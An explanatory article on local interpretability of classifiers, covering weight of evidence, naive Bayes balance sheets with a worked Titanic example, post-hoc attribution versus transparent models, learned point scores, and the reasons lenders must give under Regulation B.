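# Local interpretability in classifiers: reasons for and against each prediction, compared with post-hoc feature attribution

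## What it means to explain one prediction

A classifier is locally interpretable when each of its predictions comes with the reasons that produced it, both for and against. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. It uses features, which are measured properties of the input, such as a patient's age or the presence of a certain word. Some classifiers reach an answer by adding up parts that a person can read. For others, such as large neural networks, researchers run a second method on the trained model to estimate how much each feature helped or hurt. Both approaches can produce a list of features with plus and minus signs, and the two lists may look identical even though they were made differently.

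### Scores, thresholds and log-odds

Most classifiers compute a score from the features, often a probability, and compare it with a decision threshold to choose a class. With two classes the usual threshold is 50%, but the mathematics doesn't require it. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a classifier to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were at issue in a court case. Article 6, on fair trials, appears in 4,704 of their 9,000 training cases, and Article 9, on freedom of religion and conscience, in 41. A fixed threshold of 50% would miss nearly all cases under the rarest articles, so they tuned a separate threshold for each article, between 5% and 95%. If an article's threshold is 25%, a probability of 30% yields a "yes", and a full explanation of that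 answer has to include the threshold.

Probabilities are awkward to divide into reasons, so many classifiers work with odds. The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of its alternative, so a probability of 80% means odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.39 in this example. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 20% has log-odds of about −1.39. To convert log-odds z back to a probability, the formula is 1 / (1 + e^−z).

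The advantage of this scale is that adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Adding 0.69 doubles them. Doubling the odds lifts a probability of 50% to 67% but lifts 80% only to 89%, so the same piece of evidence is worth 17 percentage points in one case and 9 in the other, while its value in log-odds stays put. (Statisticians call the change that a piece of evidence makes to the log-odds its weight of evidence.)

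Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, give a worked case that is small enough to follow by hand. Their classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. It is a logistic regression, a model that gives each feature a learned weight, adds up the weights of the features present together with a constant, and treats the total as log-odds. The features here are word patterns. For the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", four patterns match:

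| Pattern in the sentence | Contribution to the log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| a positive word ("better") | +1.2 |
| "hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| the word "nothing" | −0.4 |
| "nothing" followed by a positive word | −0.9 |
| constant | −0.1 |

The total is 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 57%. That is above the 50% threshold, so the classifier labels the review positive.

### One case and the whole model

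The table above is a local explanation because it accounts for one output on one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. For this classifier, it would have to list every pattern and its weight, including those that do not occur in the sentence about sausages.

A model can be readable locally, for one prediction, without being readable globally, as a whole. A decision tree, for example, is a branching series of tests on the features ("is the blood pressure over 150?"), and each input follows one path from the first test to a leaf, which gives the class. A full tree with fifteen levels of yes-or-no tests has 32,767 tests and 32,768 leaves, too many for anyone to survey, but any single case passes through only fifteen tests. Standard software can list them, as scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* demonstrates. Lipton (2016), in *The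 Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made the general point that "simple enough for a person to work through" can refer to the size of the whole model or to the length of the computation for a single input. The answers to a course exercise, Politecnico di Torino's *Solution Lab1 Interpretable by design* (2025), make the same distinction, measuring the whole tree by its depth and number of nodes and a single prediction by the length of its path.

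Short paths also have limits as explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that even fifteen conditions in a row are hard to take in. A path also doesn't separate the conditions that favoured the class from those that counted against it. And the path depends on how the tree is drawn. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* that many different trees can draw exactly the same boundary between the classes. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady income and no recent default. One tree tests income first, another tests defaults first, and they agree on every applicant. If an applicant fails both tests, the first tree's path gives the lack of a steady income as the reason for refusal, and the second tree's path gives the default. Each path correctly reports what its own tree did, but neither is the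 only way to explain why the applicant was bound to be refused.

### Reasons for and reasons against

A reason for a class is a component of the explanation that raises that class's score, and a reason against it is a component that lowers the score. Whether a component raises or lowers the score depends on the point of comparison. In *Signed Evidence Flow*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) distinguish two such points: a reference score, such as the average over all cases, and the decision threshold. Suppose a screening model has an average score of −2 in log-odds (a probability of 12%) and a threshold of 0, and a patient scores −1 (27%). The patient's reasons add up to +1 relative to the average, which helps explain why the patient's risk is higher than usual, and to −1 relative to the threshold, which helps explain why the model did not raise an alarm.

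A reason in this sense is a fact about the model and need not be a cause in the world. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, where vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Without those features, the weight on vaccination partly reflects the frailty of the people who get vaccinated.

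Many explanations give only the reasons for the predicted class, but the reasons against it add information that is not in the score. Opoku and Banahene call the total of the reasons for "support" and the total of the reasons against "opposition". They measure conflict as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of the two, so it is 0 when all reasons point one way and 1 when the totals are equal. In a second, invented review, the classifier finds a single mildly positive pattern, worth 0.4, and subtracts the same constant of 0.1 as in the sausage review. With the constant counted as a reason against, the two reviews compare as follows.

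| | Sausage review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Opposition | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Score (support minus opposition) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of "positive" | 57% | 57% |
| Conflict | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Anyone who sees only the 57% will treat the two reviews alike. In the first, the classifier has a good deal of evidence, so it makes sense to check whether one of the strong reasons is a mistake. In the second, it has hardly any, and the natural response would be to get more information. Such pairs can occur at any score. For example, a net score of 0.3 is compatible with any total amount of evidence from 0.3 upwards.

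The first verdict, on the sausage review, is also more fragile in one respect. A shift of 0.3 would bring either review to the threshold, but 0.3 is about a tenth of all the evidence in the first review and three-fifths of it in the second. If every weight in the model were off by ten percent in the direction that counts against the verdict, only the sausage review's classification would change.

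It is less certain whether conflict signals error in practice. In simulated data, Opoku and Banahene found an error rate of 6% in the quarter of cases with the least conflict and 36% in the quarter with the most. That gap overstates what the measure adds, because support and opposition nearly cancel in many high-conflict cases, and a score near the threshold is already a warning sign. On several real data sets, however, conflict helped to find errors even when the model's confidence was known. The largest gains in AUC, the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct prediction, were 0.144 on a set of telescope readings and 0.091 on credit card defaults. On some other tasks, confident predictions were wrong more often when they had little conflict. So the balance of reasons is worth showing, but a rule such as "distrust every mixed case" would need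 checking on the data at hand.

### Explanations from the model and explanations from outside

A transparent model computes its prediction from parts that a person can read, so the computation is itself the explanation. The table of sausage patterns is an example, because once the classifier has found the patterns, it only adds up the right-hand column. A black-box model's computation is hidden or too complex to follow. Neural networks are the usual example, but a model made of readable parts can also be a black box. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues note that shallow decision trees may be interpretable, while large ensembles of them, which combine the outputs of many trees, remain black boxes.

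A model's transparency depends on its size and its features as well as its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with a huge number of features, or an unwieldy list of rules, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The features also have to mean something to the reader, because a short sum of anonymous or heavily processed quantities explains little, even if it is easy to recompute.

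Black-box predictions are commonly explained with post-hoc attribution. A second method takes the trained model and gives each feature a positive or negative score for one prediction. LIME and Shapley values are the best-known approaches. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) describe this as substituting one question for another. The person wants to know why the model gave this output for this input, but most methods answer the narrower question of how much each feature's value contributed.

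People also apply a second method to transparent models, and the sausage review shows why they might. The largest single reason for "positive" is the word "better", at 1.2. But "better" follows "nothing", and the three patterns that involve these words add up to −0.1. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that "hot sausages" is what tips the prediction to positive, and they built a method that rearranges the model's own reasons to show which ones weaken which others. The original list of weights was accurate, but it could mislead a reader who took each weight by itself. The rearrangement also shows that the classifier treats "nothing better than" as roughly neutral, although the phrase is high praise, and gets the right answer because of "hot sausages".

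### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to a person. This version of the distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept conflating the two.

A medical case that Lipton retells from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues can illustrate the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia assigned *lower* risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Suppose the model rates an elderly patient with asthma as low-risk. "Asthma counted against high risk" is then a faithful reason, though a doctor would find it absurd. An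 explanation that left out asthma and cited the patient's normal blood pressure would be plausible, but unfaithful if blood pressure had played no part in the prediction. The absurd explanation is more valuable here because it reveals that the model would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needs care most urgently, since patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had kept their risk down.

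Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. A text generator trained on explanations written by people can learn to comment convincingly on another model's predictions, even though nothing ties its comments to what that model did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think this may be the worst case. Asking readers whether an explanation seems right cannot expose the problem, because that measures plausibility. Tests of faithfulness have to involve the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the point from earlier research that a method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same explanation after the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones.

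Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni treat explanations read directly off a transparent model as faithful, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" requires proof. Their example is attention, a component of many neural networks that weights the parts of the input. Researchers had read these weights as built-in explanations until several studies cast doubt on that reading. The two positions are closer than they sound. In a logistic regression, a complete list of terms shows the entire path from features to score, but attention weights are one stage in a long computation, and the rest of the network can greatly transform what they pass on. Most explanations of complex models also leave out part of the computation, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

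A faithful and plausible explanation may still not be useful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists utility separately, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do, such as judging when to rely on a prediction. The choice between building a transparent classifier and explaining a black box afterwards therefore depends on faithfulness, clarity and practical demands, all of which are disputed. The dispute about faithfulness is whether an attribution made after training can match the model's computation closely enough to rely on. The dispute about clarity is whether people understand the reasons they receive and make better decisions because of them. This is doubtful, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues describe misunderstanding and over-trust of such tools as a common finding even among practitioners. The dispute about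 practical demands is how much accuracy each approach sacrifices and how much computing time and human labour it requires.

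## Predictions as sums of weighed evidence

The oldest way to give reasons for a prediction is to compute it by adding up the evidence for and against it. The classifier starts from how common a class is and adds a number for each finding, positive if the finding favours the class and negative if it counts against it. The total gives the probability. In 1878 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a unit for these numbers and called it "weight of evidence", because they add up like weights on a scale. Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and others later found the same quantity independently, as Horvitz and Heckerman recount in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (1985).

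### The unit of evidence

The weight of evidence that a finding e gives to a hypothesis h has two equivalent definitions. One compares the odds of h after and before the finding:

weight = log [ odds of h given e / odds of h ]

The other compares how probable the finding is if h is true and if it is false:

weight = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Here P(e | h) is the probability of e given h. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a fever doubles a patient's odds of having the flu. The weight is log 2, or 0.69. By the other definition, a fever is twice as likely in a patient with the flu as in a patient without it. This definition is more practical for building a classifier, because anyone with patient records can count how often each group had a fever.

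Bayes' rule connects the two. It gives the probability of the hypothesis after the finding as P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e), and the probability of its negation as P(not h | e) = P(e | not h) × P(not h) / P(e). Dividing one by the other removes P(e):

P(h | e) / P(not h | e) = [ P(h) / P(not h) ] × [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

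"Prior" and "posterior" mean before and after the finding. The prior has its own line on the balance sheet, which matters because people tend to neglect it when they judge probabilities. If 1% of patients have the flu, a fever that doubles the odds raises the probability to only about 2%. The reasons are also compared with the prior rather than with the decision threshold.

Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, show the evidence for and against a classifier's prediction that a breast tumour was malignant. The prior counted slightly against malignancy, and so did the radius and area of the cells, but the cells' concavity and compactness counted heavily in favour and outweighed the rest.

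Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use a rule of thumb to help people read the numbers. Evidence that changes the odds by a factor of less than 3 is not worth mentioning, a factor of 3 to 10 is substantial, 10 to 100 is strong, and anything above 100 is decisive. In natural logarithms, the boundaries are at about 1.15, 2.3 and 4.6.

Good showed that, apart from a constant factor, the weight of evidence is the only measure of evidence that meets three conditions: it depends only on P(e | h) and P(e | not h), it determines the posterior when combined with the prior, and its values for separate pieces of evidence add up.

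Some early medical expert systems measured evidence in other units, which caused problems. MYCIN attached a "certainty factor" to each of its if-then rules. For favourable evidence, its designers defined this as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Horvitz and Heckerman object that this share depends on the starting probability. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 99 removes about half of the doubt when it raises a probability from 1% to 50%, but 98% of the doubt when it raises one from 50% to 99%. MYCIN nevertheless stored one number per rule. INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine, added up experts' ratings of how strongly each finding suggested a disease. The ratings resembled posterior probabilities, which already reflect how common the disease is, so each additional finding counted the base rate again.

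### Naive Bayes

When there are several findings, the formula needs the probability of the whole combination in each class. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms have more than a million combinations, far too many to estimate from patient records. The naive Bayes classifier avoids this problem by assuming that the features are independent within each class. In the flu example, this means flu patients with a fever are as likely to cough as flu patients without one, and the same holds among people without flu.

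Under this assumption, the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per feature:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log [ P(x₁ | h) / P(x₁ | not h) ] + … + log [ P(xₙ | h) / P(xₙ | not h) ]

Each feature's weight is the same whatever the other features are. The classifier is a transparent model because it computes its answer by adding these terms.

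Training mostly consists of counting, but zero counts cause a problem. If none of the flu patients in the records had a rash, the estimated probability of a rash given flu is zero and its weight is minus infinity. A rash would then rule out flu regardless of the other symptoms. The standard fix is to add a small amount to each count. Szafron, Greiner and colleagues use a modified form of this fix in *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*.

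For measurements such as blood pressure, a common version of naive Bayes assumes that the values in each class follow a bell curve. If both curves have the same spread, a reading's weight is half the difference between its squared distances from the two class averages, with distances measured in standard deviations. A reading two standard deviations from the healthy average and one from the sick average has a weight of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in favour of sickness.

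### A passenger on the *Titanic*

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use naive Bayes to predict whether an adult woman travelling in third class survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The prior probability of survival is 32%, and the model's prediction is 67%. Being female is the only evidence for survival. Travelling in third class counts against it, and being an adult counts slightly against it.

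Statistical Consultants' *Titanic Survival Data* breaks down the standard table of 2,201 people aboard by class, age and sex. The weights below come from those counts, so anyone can rebuild this balance sheet.

| Entry | Among 711 survivors | Among 1,490 who died | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | −0.74 |
| Female | 344 (48.4%) | 126 (8.5%) | +1.74 |
| Third class | 178 (25.0%) | 528 (35.4%) | −0.35 |
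| Adult | 654 (92.0%) | 1,438 (96.5%) | −0.05 |
| Total (before rounding the entries) | | | +0.61 |

A total of 0.61 corresponds to a probability of 65%. Štrumbelj and Kononenko do not explain how they estimated their probabilities, so the source of the remaining two percentage points is unclear. With so many people, adding one to each count would hardly change the result, but training on only part of the data could. R Documentation's *Titanic* also notes that primary sources disagree about the exact numbers aboard, rescued and lost.

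The larger problem is that 65% is wrong, because 76 of the 165 adult women in third class (46%) survived. The model would predict survival for all of them and be wrong for 89. The passenger in the example happened to survive, so the prediction for her counts as correct.

The weights accurately describe the model's calculation, which added 1.74 for her sex and subtracted 0.35 for her class. The error comes from the independence assumption. Of all the people who died, 35% had travelled in third class, and naive Bayes uses that figure for both women and men. Among the women who died, the actual share was 84%.

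Sex and class interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Among adults, the odds of survival were 72 times as high for women as for men in first class, 68 times as high in second, and only 4.4 times as high in third. Naive Bayes uses the same weight for sex in every class, so it overestimates the chances of women in third class and underestimates those of women in first. It gives an adult woman in first class a 90% chance of survival, but 140 of the 144 (97%) survived.

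Readers can't detect this from the balance sheet, because every line in it is accurate and sounds reasonable. Comparing models can help. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied their own general explanation method to a neural network and found that the network gave the same woman a lower chance of survival because third class counted much more heavily against her.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Independence also fails when two features contain the same information. Suppose a symptom multiplies the odds of a disease by 4, and a hospital records it twice, once on the nurse's form and once on the doctor's. For a patient with the symptom who starts at even odds, the correct result is 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Naive Bayes multiplies by 4 twice and gets 16 to 1, or 94%.

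If all the other evidence points the same way, double counting makes the classifier overconfident without changing its prediction. When the evidence conflicts, double counting can also change the prediction. Suppose the patient also has a test result that divides the odds by 8. The correct odds are 4/8, or 1 to 2, so the disease is less likely than not. With the symptom counted twice, the odds are 16/8, or 2 to 1, and the classifier predicts the disease.

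Exact copies of a feature are easy to find and delete, but partial overlap is more common and harder to handle. Fever and chills, for example, often occur together, yet deleting either would lose some information.

### Conditional weights, merged features and shrinkage

An exact remedy is to weigh each feature in light of those already on the balance sheet. The conditional weight of a cough, once the fever is known, is

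log [ P(cough | fever, flu) / P(cough | fever, no flu) ]

This weight is zero for an exact copy. Once the nurse's form shows the symptom, the doctor's form is certain to show it too, whether or not the patient has the disease, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. By the laws of probability, conditional weights add up to the right total without any independence assumption.

However, the individual weights now depend on the order of the features. The *Titanic* table shows how much.

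| Entry | Naive Bayes | Sex first, then class | Class first, then sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Female | +1.74 | +1.74 | +0.92 |
| Third class | −0.35 | −1.17 | −0.35 |
| Adult (added last) | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Total | +0.61 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Probability of survival | 65% | 46% | 46% |

Both orders reach the correct 46%, but they give sex and class different weights. If sex comes first, its weight is the full average benefit of being female, and the weight of class then reflects how much less women in third class benefited. If class comes first, its weight is only the average disadvantage of third class, and the weight of sex is the smaller benefit of being female in that class. Someone who saw only the middle column would call third class a substantial reason against survival, but in the right-hand column its weight is too small to mention by the rule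 of thumb.

Neither order is more faithful to the data. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest choosing an order based on known relationships among the features. If there are none, they suggest picking an order at random or sorting by the size of the weights. Averaging over all six orders of the three features would give +1.37 for sex and −0.78 for class, and this averaging is the idea behind Shapley values.

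Conditional weights also need a lot of data. All six children in first class and all 24 in second class survived, so the conditional weight of being a child in those classes is infinite unless the counts are adjusted. With more features, most combinations never occur in the records, which is the problem that naive Bayes is meant to avoid.

A compromise is to merge only the features that clearly belong together. If "female and third class" becomes a single feature, its weight is +0.58. Adding this to the prior and the original weight for being an adult gives a probability of 45%, close to the true rate. However, the explanation is coarser because it no longer separates the contributions of sex and class to the 0.58.

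In the clinical scoring method they published in 1984, David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones calculated the ordinary weight of each symptom and then used these weights as the inputs to a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each weight by a coefficient, usually less than 1, which shrinks the weights of symptoms that overlap with others. If a symptom worth 1.39 is entered twice, the data determine only that the two coefficients should add up to 1. If they are equal, each copy contributes 0.69 and the total is the correct 1.39.

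Shrinkage keeps the balance sheet simple because every symptom still has one fixed score, but this also means it cannot account for interactions. A single shrunken weight for sex would still apply to women in every class, although the true effect was many times larger in first class than in third. A modeller would have to notice the interaction and add a feature for it.

### Balance sheets in use

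Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones developed their method for the Glasgow Dyspepsia System, which helped doctors diagnose patients with indigestion. The system could list the symptoms for and against a diagnosis with their scores, so a doctor could follow the calculation from the starting score to the final probability. Horvitz and Heckerman name it as one of the few systems that had handled changes in belief correctly. In a 2018 keynote at a machine learning conference, Spiegelhalter still recommended weight of evidence for explaining algorithms.

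Molecular biologists used a larger system, Proteome Analyst, to predict protein function. According to Szafron and colleagues, its naive Bayes classifier has 1,259 features, 14 classes and more than 2,500 training proteins. In their main example, it assigns an *E. coli* protein to the class "transport and binding proteins" with a probability of 77%. The next most likely class, "cellular processes", has a probability of 19%.

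The program draws a bar for each class and divides it into segments for the features. It uses logarithms to base 2, so a difference of one unit between two bars means a factor of 2 in the odds. The bar for the winning class, transport proteins, is about two units longer than the runner-up's, so the odds are roughly 4 to 1. The feature "inner membrane" favours the winner by 2.7 units, a factor of about 6.5. The database code IPR001757 counts against it by one unit, which halves its odds. The prior also counts slightly against it, because the training data contain 291 transport proteins and 357 proteins from the runner-up class.

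Biologists who doubt a segment can look up the training proteins behind it. Suppose a biologist expects "inner membrane" to favour cellular processes. The program shows that 32 transport proteins in the training data have this feature, compared with 6 from cellular processes. Five of those six also have the feature "protein transport", but only one of the 32 does. The biologist can then trace each protein's features back to the database entries the program took them from. While checking a prediction this way, a colleague of the developers found three mislabelled yeast proteins in the training data.

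The program splits each segment into a part for the count and a part for the size of the class, because counts alone can mislead. The feature "magnesium" occurs in 13 training proteins for energy metabolism and 7 for fatty acid metabolism, but it is stronger evidence for fatty acid metabolism because that class is much smaller. The 7 proteins are about 12% of the fatty acid class, while the 13 are about 6% of the energy class.

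Because 1,259 features are too many to show usefully on a screen, the program displays five and combines the rest in one segment. The choice of five therefore affects what the user learns. By default, the program picks the features that most favour the predicted class over the other classes. Szafron and colleagues also tried the five features that are most informative across all proteins. Two of them, "activator" and "acyltransferase", made almost no difference to the prediction for this protein, and two others favoured the runner-up class. The sum was still exact, but the display no longer explained the prediction because most of the decisive evidence was in the combined segment.

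The display also has the weaknesses of naive Bayes. The *E. coli* protein has the overlapping features "inner membrane" and "transmembrane", and the classifier gives full weight to both.

Poulin, Eisner and colleagues (2006), in *Visual Explanation of Evidence in Additive Classifiers*, generalized the approach into a framework called ExplainD. It covers other classifiers that add up evidence, including logistic regression and linear support vector machines, which score an input by a weighted sum. Users can see the evidence for a decision, test changes to the input and, where the model allows it, trace the evidence back to its source.

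### More than two classes

With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other. With more than two, a reason needs a stated alternative, since a fever may favour flu over a cold but not over pneumonia. Proteome Analyst therefore compares classes in pairs. If it compared one class with all the others together, the evidence would generally no longer be a sum of separate contributions from each feature, as it is in naive Bayes. This is because "not flu" is a mixture of colds, pneumonia and everything else, and features that are independent within each disease are generally not independent within the mixture. A comparison with thousands of diseases at once would also be hard to interpret.

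Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose ruling out the alternatives in groups. To explain a diagnosis of flu, their method might first give the evidence for viral over bacterial diseases and then the evidence for flu over the other viral ones. Each step has its own prior, weights for and against, and total. The process ends when only the predicted class is left.

The classifier used to demonstrate the method assigns news articles to one of six sections of a website. For one article, it predicts "business" with a probability of 75%.

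| Step | Kept | Ruled out | Prior | Weight of evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | business, social media, world | entertainment, lifestyle, technology | 0.03 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| 2 | business, social media | world | 0.02 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| 3 | business | social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

The totals correspond to probabilities of 88%, 98% and 87%, which multiply to the classifier's 75%. The table also shows that the evidence against "world" is strong, but the evidence for "business" over "social media" is weak, and that step depends largely on "business" being the more common section.

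Some classes, such as diseases, fall into natural groups. For others, the method searches for the group that contains the predicted class and has the most evidence in its favour, with a penalty for uneven splits. If each step removes about half of the classes, narrowing a thousand classes to one takes about ten steps. A different grouping would explain the same prediction differently, so the groups, like the order of the features, are a choice that the reader should know about.

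The news classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Unlike a naive Bayes model, it does not compute the probability of a feature given a class, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate these probabilities with a second model fitted to the forest's predictions. The balance sheet looks the same as before, but its entries are estimates of the forest's behavior rather than the terms the forest used to compute its answer.

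One test of the estimates used a classifier whose true weights were known. The estimates became more accurate with more data and less accurate with more features. But both the classifier and the second model were naive Bayes, so the test could not show how large the errors become when the classifier being explained does not treat its features as independent.

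## Point scores and additive models learned from data

Point scores and additive models are transparent, like naive Bayes, but they learn all their weights together, which corrects much of the double counting.

### The case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that nobody should use a black box for decisions such as bail or medical treatment if a transparent model performs equally well. Her central argument is that an explanation matching the black box everywhere would be a readable copy that made the black box unnecessary, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

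Even occasional errors matter, because the person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. If an explanatory model agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, in the other 10% it explains a prediction that the black box did not make.

An explanation model can match every prediction of the original model and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with both, and COMPAS seems to use them nonlinearly, so the linear model may have used race to make up for nonlinear effects it could not represent.

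Rudin also objects to COMPAS on practical grounds. It ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know they need to. It also needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

The central argument rules out a short account of a complicated model's whole computation, but not true statements about single predictions, which can be incomplete without being false. For example, "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" may be exactly right, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin replies that such statements are rarely sufficient, partly because the smallest useful change differs from person to person. One applicant could easily pay off $1,000, while another would find it easier to work more hours.

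Rudin's recommendation also assumes that an equally accurate transparent model usually exists, which depends partly on cost. She proposed that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when such a model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well transparent alternatives perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposed ban, with the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

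### Point scores

A point score, or scorecard, assigns small whole numbers of points to a few features and converts the total into a probability. Doctors have designed hundreds of these scores by hand. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces one of them, CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of a stroke. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or older. The risk rises from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six.

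Ustun and Rudin developed RiskSLIM, a method that learns such cards from data. It produced the following card, which predicts whether a person released from prison will be arrested within three years.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
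| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Converting the probabilities to log-odds shows that each point adds exactly 1 and that the constant is −1. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither of them for a local ordinance, scores 2. The log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 73.1%. A 40-year-old with the same record scores 0, which gives 26.9%. Points on different cards are not comparable, though. A CHADS₂ point adds only about 0.4 to the log-odds.

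RiskSLIM looks for the card that minimizes

average logistic loss + λ × number of features used

The logistic loss for one person is the negative logarithm of the probability that the card gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Each extra row adds a penalty of λ, so a feature is included only if it lowers the average loss by at least λ. Points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10.

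With 20 candidate features, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible cards, too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM replaces the loss with an approximation made of flat surfaces that is easier to compute. As it searches, it improves the approximation and discards groups of cards that can't contain the best one. It can then prove how close its card is to the best possible. If the best card still predicts poorly, the modeller knows that the restrictions are the cause and can relax them.

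A common shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, but small weights can disappear in the rounding. If five features have a weight of 0.4 each, all five round to zero. A person with all five then loses 2 in log-odds, enough to lower a predicted probability from 88% to 50%.

A score card can be easy to read and still be bad. Rudin mentions a 1928 parole score that counted being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. The format helps because anyone who sees the card can object to those items.

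### The reasons a lender must give

Lenders also use point scores. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to tell refused applicants why they were refused, or that they have a right to know. The reasons must be specific, and it is not enough to say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", according to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*. The official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

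Suppose a lender's card has a pass mark of 20, and an applicant scores 16. Under the commentary, the lender can find the main reasons for the rejection by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants. The numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant | Just passed (average) | Shortfall | All applicants (average) | Shortfall |
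|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Debt relative to income | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Time in current job | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 21 | 5 | 27 | 11 |

Debt is the main reason on the first comparison, and late payments on the second. Both are correct for the same card, because a reason depends on the point of comparison. In the notice, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see its relevance.

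A lender that uses a scorecard can fill in this table from its own records. If the model is a black box, the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution by post-hoc attribution, and any error in the attribution may end up in the notice.

The duty to give reasons remained in force through several changes in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2022 circular on refusals that result from complex algorithms, according to the list in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The CFPB left the regulation in force and did not dispute what the documents said, as the National Consumer Law Center notes in its summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

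The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. The three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination and special credit programs rather than the statement of reasons. Two organizations sued over the amendments in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

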